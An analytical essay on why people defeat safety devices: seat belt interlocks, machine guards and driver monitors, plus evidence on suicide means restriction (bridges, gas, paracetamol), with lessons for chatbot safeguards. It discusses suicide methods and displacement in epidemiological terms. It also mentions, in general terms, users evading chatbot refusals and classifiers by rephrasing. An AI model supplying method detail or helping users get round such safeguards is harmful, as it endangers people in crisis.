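Some drivers compensate for a seat belt by taking more risks but still wear it, while other people disable a protection altogether. How many do so depends partly on whether the device needs their help to work. US regulators learned this in 1974, when nearly every new car had a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front fastened their seat belts. By the end of that year, about a third of owners said someone had disconnected the device.

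### Two meanings of "active" and "passive"

In injury-prevention research, passive protection works without any action by the person protected, while active protection works only if that person acts. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) gives the example of drinking water. A city that purifies its supply provides passive protection, while a city that tells residents to boil their water relies on active protection. Vehicle engineers use the terms differently. They use "active safety" for features that help prevent a crash, such as brakes, and "passive safety" for features that protect people during one, such as belts, airbags and the car's frame. Clearer names for these are crash avoidance and crash protection.

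A manual seat belt is therefore "passive safety" to an engineer and active protection to an injury researcher. The distinctions are independent, so every combination exists:

| | Active protection (the person must act) | Passive protection (the person need not act) |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoidance | Brake pedal | Electronic stability control, which corrects a skid by itself |
| Crash protection | Manual seat belt | Airbag |

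The injury-prevention sense of "active" and "passive" matters more for circumvention, because a person can defeat active protection by doing nothing but has to take a deliberate step to defeat passive protection.

### Haddon's matrix

William Haddon, a physician and the first head of the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), divided the course of an injury into three phases. His 1970 description of them appears in AAAM's *The Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (2021). The pre-crash phase covers what makes a crash more likely, such as drunken driving and blowouts. The crash phase covers what determines how badly people are hurt once a crash has begun, such as whether they are thrown onto the road. In the post-crash phase, poor emergency care can kill people who survived the impact.

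Haddon's matrix lists what someone could change about the person, the vehicle and the surroundings before, during and after a crash. For the vehicle, good brakes help before the crash, an airbag during it, and a system that calls the emergency services automatically after it.

The matrix was partly an argument against concentrating on causes. Baker and Haddon wanted priority for whatever prevented the most harm, even if it had nothing to do with the cause. Alcohol played a part in at least half of the crashes in which the driver at fault died, but they did not conclude that governments should put most of their effort into changing drinkers. They pointed out that airbags and guardrails can save people in crashes set off by intoxicated, inexperienced or suicidal drivers. A guardrail works the same way whatever made the car leave the road. A safeguard with that property would be useful to a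 chatbot's maker, which often cannot tell why a user is asking.

They also had evidence that persuasion did little. In a town with two television cables, researchers showed professionally made seat belt messages to viewers on only one cable. The messages ran many times and did not increase belt use. A national version would have cost about $7 million.

### How the ignition interlock worked

Before the 1972 model year, only about a fifth of Americans who had lap belts wore them, and one in twenty of those who had shoulder belts wore them. NHTSA wanted passive protection, mainly airbags, but the technology was not ready. From January 1972 it let carmakers instead install a warning light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Owners soon found they could permanently silence the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

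The interlock was meant to close this loophole. NHTSA required it from August 1973 in all new cars that lacked passive protection. A seat sensor and a logic circuit checked that the driver sat down first and then either latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. The driver had to repeat this sequence at every start, and the starter motor did not turn if the steps came in the wrong order. The belt was still active protection because it did nothing for a person who left it off, and the interlock only made leaving it off inconvenient.

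NHTSA had hardly tested the idea. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a history and assessment of belt technology, found only one earlier trial that the agency had funded, in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars without any reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer, and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, but they had little reason to do so in a car they would soon return.

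### What owners did with it

The interlock worked at first. In February 1974, 64% of people in the front seats of 1974 models wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 3% in 1973 models. By June 1975, the figure for 1974 models had fallen to 35%.

*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) helps to explain the fall. Their polling company, under contract to NHTSA, telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars in 19 cities. Of these, 33% said that someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% left it connected but bypassed it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. A further 23% wanted to disable it but had not, mostly because they had never got around to it or thought it too complicated. Only 2% of drivers gave the law as their reason.

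The drivers mostly complained that the belt was inconvenient, uncomfortable, or pointless on short trips. Some felt trapped. About 6% of all drivers had bypassed the interlock so they could run the engine while parked, to warm it up or work on it, and 5% opposed the device on principle. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote in a column that she had bypassed hers, and cited an insurance industry study in which 41% of drivers had done the same.

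Malfunctions also gave drivers a reason to disable the interlock. Nineteen percent reported a malfunction, and 9% had found that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. Half of those with a fault were still driving with it. Both faults and disabling became more common as cars aged. Among people who had owned the car for up to six months, 30% had a disabled interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months.

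Westefeld and Phillips strongly emphasize comfort. Among drivers who reported no discomfort, 72% said they wore both belts, compared with 7% of those who reported the most discomfort. The comparison is partly circular, because two of the five answers that counted as discomfort were bypassing the interlock and wearing the shoulder belt incorrectly. Discomfort probably mattered, but less than these figures suggest.

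People who drove more were more likely to have disabled the interlock, and so to lack its protection. The share rose from 28% of those driving under 10,000 miles a year to 43% of those driving 20,000 or more. Frequent drivers encountered the device more often and had more to gain by disabling it.

### How Congress ended it

The law did little to stop owners from disconnecting interlocks. NHTSA (1974) held that a dealer could not disconnect one as part of a sale, and supported a bill to extend the ban to repair shops, but the bill would not have applied to owners. Many drivers complained to their representatives anyway. On October 27, 1974, little more than a year after the requirement took effect, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Senator Thomas Eagleton then asked about disconnecting the devices in cars already on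 the road, and NHTSA replied that it had no rule on this.

After the repeal, three systems were on sale in the 1975 model year, because some cars were shipped with the interlock disconnected but its light and buzzer still working. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, compared the three systems using interviews with 3,153 drivers and roadside observations of some of those drivers.

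| System in the car when new | Disabled | Drivers who said they wore a belt | Drivers seen wearing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Not applicable | 24% | 31% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 4% | 33% | 44% |
| Light and buzzer until the driver sat down and then buckled up | 20% | 70% | 65% |
| Interlock | 36% | 50% | 50% |

The continuous buzzer increased belt use more than the interlock did, although it could not stop anyone from driving. It irritated drivers enough to make them buckle up, and they were less likely to disconnect it. The comparison has weaknesses: the systems were not randomly assigned, only 326 of the drivers had the continuous buzzer, and interlock owners had about a month longer to disconnect theirs and knew that Congress had just rejected the device. But the difference in belt use is large and appears in both the observations and the interviews.

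The table also shows that a safety device can be ineffective even when few people disable it. Almost nobody bothered to disconnect the short buzzer, which became the national standard, but it had little effect on belt use. In a separate trial with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with an eight-second chime wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

The interlock did not create a lasting habit of wearing seat belts. Robertson, in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, found that two-thirds of drivers in 1976 models wore no belt, with similar results for 1974 and 1975 models, many of which had once had interlocks. Regulators also remained wary for decades, and NHTSA did not publish a rule requiring much longer warnings until January 2025. The new front-seat warning must sound for at least 30 seconds unless the person buckles up first. NHTSA's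 *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) has since given carmakers until September 2028 to comply.

### Automatic belts and the State Farm decision

After 1974 NHTSA went back to passive protection. A 1978 national survey suggested that the public would accept it. By two to one, people preferred automatic protection in new cars to technology or laws that forced them to buckle up.

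NHTSA's 1977 rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which moved into place when the occupant sat down or shut the door. NHTSA initially expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned automatic belts for about 99%. Most of these belts would have a buckle that let the owner detach them and leave them off permanently. NHTSA reasoned that a detached belt was no different from a manual belt. It could no longer predict much benefit from a requirement that would cost about $1 billion, so it withdrew the rule.

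Insurance companies sued, and in June 1983 they won in the Supreme Court. *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983) held that NHTSA had not adequately explained its decision. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, since its doubts concerned only the belts. Five of them also rejected its reasoning about the belts. People have to fasten a manual belt on every trip, so laziness and forgetfulness reduce its use. A detachable automatic belt works unless someone chooses to detach it, and it keeps working once reattached, so inertia favors its use.

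Experience partly supported both sides. NHTSA's next rule, which took effect in stages from September 1986, again allowed detachable belts. General Motors attached one design to the door so that occupants could slide in under it, but most people unlatched it to get out and used it as an ordinary belt. Even so, field studies found that more people wore this belt than wore manual ones. Other designs had a motorized shoulder belt and a manual lap belt. Many people forgot the lap belt, and without it they could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. Automatic belts were also cumbersome and unreliable, and within a few years carmakers had turned to airbags with manual belts.

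### Comparing airbags with belts

A seat belt is much better than an airbag for anyone who wears it. According to the Transportation Research Board, belts reduce the risk of death in a car crash by about 45% for people in the front seats, while airbags alone reduce deaths by about 10%. But these figures describe the devices in use, and a belt that hangs by the door saves nobody. Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection* calls the reduction in deaths across all drivers, whether or not they use the device, its field effectiveness. Roughly,

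field effectiveness = effectiveness when used × share of people who use it

When nobody disables airbags, 100% of people use them and their field effectiveness stays at 10%. The field effectiveness of belts depends on how many people wear them. In 1984 about 14% did, which gives 45% × 14%, or about 6%, so airbags in every car would have prevented more deaths. Belts overtake airbags once more than 22% of people wear them, because 45% × 22% is about 10%. In 2022 NHTSA put belt use in front seats at 91.6%, which gives a field effectiveness of about 41%.

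This multiplication overstates what belts achieve, because people who don't wear them crash more. When 75% of Americans wore belts, only about 40% of drivers in severe crashes were wearing one. Using 40% instead of 75% cuts the estimate from 34% to 18%, which is still well above the figure for airbags.

*Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death* (1975), a paper from the years of the interlock dispute, credited passive approaches with "great and lasting effectiveness" and active ones with far less. This was a fair description of seat belts when hardly anyone wore them, but it proved too strong as a general rule. Laws and enforcement later made belts, an active device, one of the most effective protections in the car. NHTSA estimates that belts saved about 147,000 lives from 1975 to 2001. Airbags saved about 8,400 from 1987 to 2001, when many cars still lacked them.

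Passive protection has its clearest advantage with people who will not cooperate. Laws and habit got most drivers to wear seat belts, but those who still refuse have more traffic violations, crash more often and drink more alcohol than those who buckle up. A safeguard for vulnerable chatbot users faces a similar group, so even if most users cooperate, those in most danger may not.

### Guards on industrial machines

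Factory workers disable safeguards too, usually to get their work done. Many machines have a guard with an interlock that stops the dangerous parts when someone opens the guard. In 2006 the German federation of statutory accident insurers, then called the HVBG, reported on a survey of metalworking firms. It estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on their machines, permanently or from time to time. This is close to the 33% to 36% of drivers with a disabled interlock, though that may be a coincidence.

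Workers say they disable guards so they can see the tool better, clear a jam without a full restart, or set up a new job faster. Often the designer planned only for normal production and forgot that somebody would have to adjust, clean and repair the machine.

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, tells designers to find out whether anyone would have a motive to defeat the interlock, and to remove or reduce that motive if they can. For example, a machine might have a mode for setting it up, in which it runs slowly with the guard open only while the worker holds down a control. The standard calls for further obstacles only if a motive remains, such as hiding the switch or using a coded one that everyday objects cannot operate.

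A chatbot's maker can only partly follow this order. A machine operator wants a finished part and doesn't want to be hurt, so a better design can provide the part safely. A person in a suicidal crisis may want exactly what the safeguard withholds, and no redesign should supply it. But many people get around a chatbot's protections for other reasons. A nurse, a novelist or a grieving relative may meet a refusal that protects nobody. Reducing such refusals gives fewer people a reason to learn and share workarounds.

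### Drivers who evade attention monitoring

The 1974 problem has returned with driver-assistance systems. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed on suitable roads, but the driver has to stay attentive and ready to take over. For years the car checked this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. Some drivers attached weights to the wheel to imitate a hand, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a device made for this purpose.

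In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent alerts and more checks, and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough. It noted that crashes had continued after the update, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse.

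The objection about reversing the remedy resembles NHTSA's own 1981 objection to detachable belts. The regulator also shifted its focus from defeat gadgets to the car's system for monitoring the driver. Stopping the sale of one gadget does nothing about the next, but a camera that watches the driver's eyes makes a weight on the wheel useless. Drivers can try to fool cameras too, but doing so is harder.

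### What predicts whether people disable a device

Four properties seem to matter most. No experiment has separated their effects, so the evidence for each comes from comparing devices that also differ in other ways.

How much a safety device obstructs people is the best-supported explanation for why they disable it. Among the 1975 cars, the rate of disabling rose from 4% for a brief buzzer to 20% for a continuous one and 36% for the interlock. The Transportation Research Board concluded that a belt system must be intrusive enough to make people act, but not more intrusive than they will tolerate. If owners disable the system, its effect can fall to zero. Small changes in what a device blocks may make a large difference to whether people accept it. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which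 about 80% of participants would accept an interlock on the gearshift and only 32% favored one on the ignition. A driver with a gearshift interlock can still start the engine to warm it up.

People also disable devices that act when there is no need. The 1974 interlock needlessly blocked every driver who wanted to idle in the driveway, and the 9% whose cars would not start even with the belt fastened. A driver who unplugged the sensor to warm up the engine then had no interlock on the highway either. Similarly, a chatbot user who learns to rephrase questions to get around pointless refusals about a crime novel keeps that skill, and may still have it in a crisis a year later.

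Visibility probably matters as well, because people rarely set out to remove a device they never notice. A driver hears a buzzer on every trip, but an airbag stays behind a cover until a crash. The best safeguard may be one that only people at risk encounter, as with seat belt reminders, which habitual belt users seldom or never hear. Hiding a safeguard completely is harder to justify in a chatbot, because users can fairly expect to know that someone may read their messages or alert a relative.

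The remaining property is how easily a person can disable the device. Among drivers, 33% had a disabled interlock. Pulling out one plug accounted for 23 of those percentage points, and cutting wires for only 2. Many of the 23% who wanted to disable theirs but hadn't would presumably have done so if it had taken a single switch.

A car owner could also disable an interlock once and benefit for years. Chatbot users can do the same with some settings, for example by removing a contact from their account. But getting around a refusal may take new effort in each conversation, like buckling the belt behind your back every time you start the car. Only 13% of drivers in 1974 used workarounds like that.

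### Passive protection can also fail or injure

Passive protection can cause harm. Airbags inflate with enough force to kill someone who is too close. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of the victims were children or drivers sitting near the wheel. Nearly all of these deaths happened in cars built before 1998, after which manufacturers made airbags less forceful. Separately, defective inflators made by the Japanese company Takata have killed at least 28 people in the United States by spraying metal fragments into the car.

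These deaths are serious, but the 8,400 lives saved by 2001 outnumber the 290 deaths by about 29 to 1, even though the death count covers four more years. Children in the front seat fared worse, suffering a large share of the harm and gaining little. A passive device that makes people safer on average can still make some people less safe, and they can't protect themselves by declining to use it. NHTSA responded by allowing some owners at special risk to install a switch that turned the airbag off, and by changing the standard for airbags.

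A passive safeguard in a chatbot could also harm some users. An automatic alert to a parent might help most teenagers but endanger one whose parent is violent. This risk is a reason to study who is harmed and make exceptions for them, but a weak reason to rely on active protection instead, because active protection doesn't help people who fail to act.

### Which chatbot layers are passive?

A designer can test each layer of protection by asking whether it still works if the user does nothing to help. It is also worth listing the ways a user could defeat each layer.

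| Layer | Does the user have to act? | How a user could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | No | By misleading the model |
| Classifiers | No | By keeping signs of danger out of the messages |
| Crisis resources | Yes, by making contact | By doing nothing |
| Account-level signals | No | By using another account or service |
| Human reviewers | No | By avoiding the flags that reviewers rely on |
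| Outside contacts | Yes, at the start, unless a parent sets them up | By never naming anyone, or by removing the contact |

Crisis resources are like manual seat belts in this list because they work only if people use them. Every chatbot offered a referral in the scripted conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran, but the protection depends on how many people call, and counting referrals doesn't measure that.

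An outside contact is closer to the detachable automatic belt. An adult has to choose someone once, perhaps on a good day, and doesn't have to do anything more for the alerts to work. As White argued about belts, a user who forgets about the protection still has it, because removing it takes deliberate effort.

Training and classifiers pass the test but are weaker than an airbag in one respect. An airbag's sensor measures how suddenly the car slows down, which a driver who is about to crash can't control. A classifier evaluates what the user chooses to write, so the user can sometimes avoid triggering it even though they can't switch it off.

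## Barriers that delay a person who could still get past them

A classifier that some users can avoid may still protect them if avoiding it takes time. Much of the evidence for this comes from suicide prevention, because nearly all its physical barriers leave other methods available. For example, a barrier on one bridge leaves other bridges unprotected, and painkillers remain on sale when packs are made smaller. Even so, deaths have often fallen after governments introduced such measures.

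Means restriction is the prevention of suicide by making a lethal method harder to reach. The argument for it has four premises:

- Many suicidal crises are short.
- People in a crisis are often ambivalent, so an obstacle can be enough to stop them.
- A barrier buys time, and most people do not use that time to find another method.
- Most people who get through the crisis alive do not die by suicide later.

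*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that even when people switch methods, more of them survive if the most lethal methods are out of reach. This doesn't depend on the four premises and would hold even if every crisis lasted for months and everyone tried again.

### How long a crisis lasts

Many people who attempt suicide do so soon after first thinking of it. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* covers 2,274 people who came to a Japanese hospital after an attempt. Suicidal thoughts had begun on the day of the attempt for 59.7% of them and more than a week earlier for 18.6%. *Studies to evaluate the impact of the 1998 UK legislation* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) describes interviews in Oxford with 60 patients who had taken an overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen). Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and a quarter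 within 15 minutes. Seven had considered it for more than a week.

These figures measure the time between a thought and an act, which may be much shorter than the crisis. *Free responsibility of the decision for an assisted suicide*, a German paper on waiting periods, argues that people often need six months or more to recover from the events behind a wish to die, such as a divorce or the death of someone close. The interviews also left out everyone who died, who may have planned for longer.

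Both accounts can be right, because a person may be in trouble for half a year but in immediate danger for only an hour. A barrier only needs to last through that hour, but it has to stay in place because the danger can return. It protects the minority who plan for weeks less well.

### Ambivalence

*When to quit*, a paper on decisions in a suicidal crisis, describes people who feel drawn toward both escape and survival. Waiting gives them time to reconsider or find help, but it can feel harder and harder to bear while the distress lasts. People who survive a suicide attempt usually come to regret it, according to *Exploration-Exploitation and Suicidal Behavior in Borderline Personality Disorder and Depression*. That regret is weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can report it and they may not have felt it before the attempt.

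It is also unclear how much ambivalence protects a person at the moment they decide to act. According to the *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, some people push their doubts aside at that moment without resolving them. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people described a sudden decision, and one said the doubts had been "not resolved, just … silenced." A safeguard that relies on the person's doubts may therefore fail when they need it, though it could still keep someone from reaching that point or delay an attempt until the doubts return. In the ambivalence model, access to lethal means is arguably the most important factor in whether a person goes from thinking about suicide to attempting it.

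### Barriers at bridges

The net along the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, completed in January 2024, is a good test of whether an incomplete barrier deters people, because it does not make death there impossible. *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) reports that suicides fell 73%, from 2.48 a month before the installation to 0.67 a month in the first year after it. *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that four people died there in 2025, compared with about 30 a year before the net.

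Shin and colleagues suggest that the net no longer matches what people had imagined and may give the bridge's staff more chances to reach them. The researchers could not tell whether some people died elsewhere instead. A man who had survived an attempt at the bridge told Rodríguez that he expected people to find other ways and that the money should have gone to mental health care.

His objection is about displacement, which means switching to another method, product or service when one is blocked. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reviews before-and-after studies of bridges, cliffs, railways and one other kind of site for evidence of displacement. The table gives its estimates for barriers and other physical restrictions used alone. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.09 means deaths fell by 91%.

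| Suicides counted | Rate after ÷ rate before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the restricted site | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| By the same method, anywhere | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| By any method | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

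The studies found no clear displacement, though the fourth row is consistent with some. Opponents of barriers could fairly point out that the studies also found no clear fall in suicides overall. But these sites account for only about 1% of suicides in Australia, where researchers have counted them. If barriers prevented every death at such sites and nobody went elsewhere, the last ratio would be 0.99, which studies of this size could not distinguish from no effect.

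The best-known case of displacement came from Toronto. Sinyor and Levitt's *Effect of a Barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on Suicide Rates* found that a barrier ended an average of 9.3 deaths a year at the viaduct, but suicides by jumping across the city stayed the same and deaths at other bridges rose. With more years of data, the same research group found no lasting change at other sites and attributed the earlier result to heavy press coverage of the viaduct. Global News' *Barrier implemented at Toronto bridge helping to prevent suicides* reports that the city averaged 257 suicides a year in the 11 years before 2003 and 234 in the 11 years after. The researchers credited the barrier with only part of that fall.

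Many reviews cover means restriction, but the evidence behind them is narrow. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 systematic reviews and rated 12 of them critically low in quality. Ten of the 20 reviews covered jumping, but together they drew on only 22 studies. One older review had found that deaths fell by 86% at sites with barriers but rose by 44% at nearby sites. Too and colleagues attribute that rise mostly to the first Toronto study.

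Some people may not switch to another site because they are attached to a particular place. In an Australian study, more than 70% of those who died at frequently used sites lived over five kilometers away. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* found that people had traveled farther to Melbourne's West Gate Bridge than to other bridges, but did not start making longer trips to other sites after a barrier was installed there. After a South Korean bridge got a barrier, deaths fell by 74% and staff had to intervene with fewer people, according to *Change in incidents of suicidal acts after intervention on a bridge*, which suggests that some people had stopped coming.

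### Household gas

In the early 1960s, household gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next decade, suppliers switched to much less poisonous gas for reasons that had nothing to do with suicide. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that gas suicides there fell by 85% and all suicides by a third between 1962–63 and 1970–71.

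Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell among men and women of all ages as domestic gas became less poisonous. He argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have caused the decline. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, added that unemployment was rising at the time, and that higher unemployment had previously been associated with more suicides in Britain.

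Some displacement probably occurred. Suicides by other methods rose by 28% in one comparison for England and Wales. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, found that deaths from drug overdoses partly offset the gains among women and younger men. Results also varied widely between countries. The first column of figures below comes from dividing the rates that Lim and colleagues report, and the periods differ by country.

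| Country | Gas as a share of suicides beforehand | Change in gas suicides | Change in all suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 43% | −85% | −33% |
| Scotland | 46% | −95% | −10% |
| Switzerland | 16% | −52% | −18% |
| Netherlands | 21% | −97% | +31% |
| West Germany | 12% | −97% | +12% |
| Belgium | 4% | −87% | +34% |

Displacement cannot explain most of the rise in other suicides in Belgium, although the last three rows seem to show it on a huge scale. Gas suicides there fell by about 0.6 per 100,000 people, while suicides by other methods rose by about 5.9. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched methods, they would account for only about a tenth of the rise, so something else must have caused the rest.

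Scotland provides stronger evidence that people switched methods. Gas suicides there fell by 4.0 per 100,000 and other suicides rose by about 3.1, so switching could have canceled about three-quarters of the benefit. But Kreitman and Platt found that suicides by methods other than gas correlated with unemployment in Britain at 0.88 from 1955 to 1980, so some of the Scottish rise would probably have happened anyway. Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of gas, pesticides, medicines and vehicle exhaust and concluded that restrictions reduced deaths from the restricted poison without an equivalent shift to other methods.

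### Smaller packs of painkillers

A limit on pack sizes is much easier to get around than a change in the gas supply. The UK introduced one for paracetamol in September 1998. Gunnell and Hawton's group compared paracetamol deaths in England and Wales with the number projected from the earlier trend. Over the next 11 years there were 765 fewer deaths than expected, a reduction of 43%, or 36% on a more cautious assumption. Deaths from other drugs fell too, but by less and without a sudden drop when the law took effect.

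Not everyone accepts that the law caused the fall in deaths. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) discusses an analysis that found little evidence for the law's effect, even though deaths fell from 212 to 154 a year. Studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths. Hospital treatment also improved over the period. In the longer analysis, the sudden drop disappeared when the researchers moved the starting date to January 1998, when smaller packs began to reach the shops.

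Some of the patients interviewed in Oxford got past the limit easily. Nine of the 60 had known about it and worked around it, and four of the ten who tried to buy more than the limit at once succeeded. Of the 58 who answered, 52 said that smaller packs would not have prevented their overdose. Ireland had a lower limit on pack size than the UK, but overdoses there were about the same size because people used more packs.

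The law may have saved lives mainly by making overdoses less dangerous. The earlier work in Oxford found that people took smaller overdoses after the law. Non-fatal overdoses treated at the Oxford hospital did not fall after 1998, averaging 602 a year compared with 567 before, but Steeg and colleagues cite a review of studies elsewhere in which hospital admissions fell by 11 to 31 percent in five of six. Many people use whatever is already at home, so a limit in the shops can protect them passively, even though they never encounter it during the crisis.

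*Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* estimates that overdoses of paracetamol alone still lead to about 50,000 hospital visits a year in England. Australia introduced its own pack limits in February 2025, too recently for a full evaluation, according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*.

### What happens to people who survive the crisis

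Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. After an average of 26 years, 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Supporters of barriers often cite this result against the claim that anyone determined to die will find a way.

The study is good evidence against that claim, but it doesn't show that these people were out of danger. The other 6% is about 31 people. At a suicide rate of 12 per 100,000 a year, roughly the American average, a group of this size would have had fewer than two suicides in 26 years. Some of the 31 deaths may not have been suicides, but the group's risk was clearly well above average.

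Another person stopped each of the people Seiden studied, and could then take them to a hospital or stay with them. People who hesitate long enough for a stranger to step in may also be more ambivalent than those who don't. Seiden's result therefore supports intervention more directly than it supports barriers. A barrier that turns someone away and leaves them alone might do less for them in the following weeks.

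### OxyContin and heroin

In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, replaced its tablets with a version harder to misuse. *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (Cicero, Ellis and Surratt, 2012) surveyed more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8% in less than two years. Among people who had used both versions, 24% had found a way to defeat the new tablet, and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

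The new tablet worked fairly well as a barrier to one product, but the result for overdose deaths as a whole was much worse. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change and grew faster where heroin had been easier to get. They estimated that each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Heroin deaths might also have risen for other reasons, but the timing and geography make it hard to dismiss the explanation that people switched to heroin.

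Opioid dependence helps explain the difference from suicide barriers. An acute suicidal crisis often eases if the person waits, but opioid withdrawal gets worse before it gets better, and the craving comes back. A dependent person also had a cheap substitute and often knew where to find it.

### Gamblers who exclude themselves

In self-exclusion, a gambler signs up to have a casino, or every licensed operator in a country, refuse their bets for a set period. This is closer to the case of an ambivalent chatbot user, because the same person asks for the barrier and later tries to get past it.

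Many people break self-exclusion agreements. Ladouceur, Jacques and colleagues (2000), in *Analysis of a Casino's Self-Exclusion Program*, questioned people signing up at a Quebec casino. Among those who had excluded themselves before, 36% had returned to the casino during the earlier ban and 50% had gambled on other games, while 30% had stopped gambling completely. Sweden's national register, introduced in 2019, covers all licensed operators. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed online gamblers there and found that 38% of those who had used the register had gambled anyway, most commonly at online casinos. Only about 7% of the sample had ever signed up, so the 38% is based on a small number of people.

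A self-exclusion scheme can help even if some people get past it. Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues (2010), in *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, followed up 113 people who had signed up to be banned from casinos in Missouri. Half of those who later tried to enter a casino got in, but most of the group gambled less and had fewer problems than before. The researchers credited enrollment more than enforcement of the ban. People who enroll have already decided to cut down, so some would have improved without the scheme.

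### When a leaky barrier still saves lives

Displacement reduces the benefit of a barrier in two ways that multiply together:

share of the benefit lost = share of people who switch × how deadly the replacement is compared with the original

A suicide barrier keeps half its benefit even if everyone it stops switches to a method half as deadly, and three quarters if only half of them switch. *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, written before the Golden Gate net went up, pessimistically assumed that everyone the barrier stopped would attempt suicide another way, and counted only the lives saved because other methods are less lethal.

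The same formula shows what went wrong with OxyContin. If two-thirds of people switch to another drug, a replacement one and a half times as deadly cancels the whole benefit. The formula is rough because it treats a drug habit as a single event, but it still shows that a barrier can do net harm when the alternative is worse.

A barrier that people can bypass is therefore most likely to save lives when the alternative is less lethal, slower or less familiar. A less lethal alternative reduces the harm among people who switch. Fewer people switch to a slower or less familiar one, provided that the delay outlasts the most dangerous part of the crisis. For half the Oxford patients, a delay of several hours would have been longer than the time from first thought to overdose, but it would have done little for someone in opioid withdrawal.

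### Does a refusal buy time?

If delay is all that counts, a chatbot's refusal is a much weaker barrier than a net or a fence, because a user can rephrase the question within seconds and can often find similar information through a search engine. Even the shortest crises in the Oxford interviews lasted longer than a few seconds. The reductions at bridges, such as the 91% in Too and colleagues' analysis, therefore cannot be carried over to chatbots.

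Information also differs from a physical method because people keep it. A barrier on a bridge works again the next time someone comes, but a person who gets a dangerous answer on a calm day still has it during a crisis months later. A chatbot therefore needs to withhold such detail even when the user shows no sign of distress. But knowing about a method doesn't give a person the means to use it, so physical barriers can still protect someone after a chatbot's safeguards fail.

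Some evidence suggests that information affects what people do. Of the 60 Oxford patients, eight had looked up suicide methods online, and five of them said this had influenced their choice. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* found that suicides by one method in Germany nearly tripled between 2007 and 2015, though the financial crisis may have contributed. Both studies predate today's chatbots. Because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and fit its answers to the person asking, a web search may be a poorer substitute for one than it seems.

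The painkiller law seems to have reduced deaths even though determined people could get around it and many overdoses still happened. A chatbot that withholds specific detail may likewise make some attempts less dangerous without preventing them. Even if it doesn't delay anyone for long, it would also protect people who never try to get past it, such as someone who asks an indirect question, gets a general answer and stops there.

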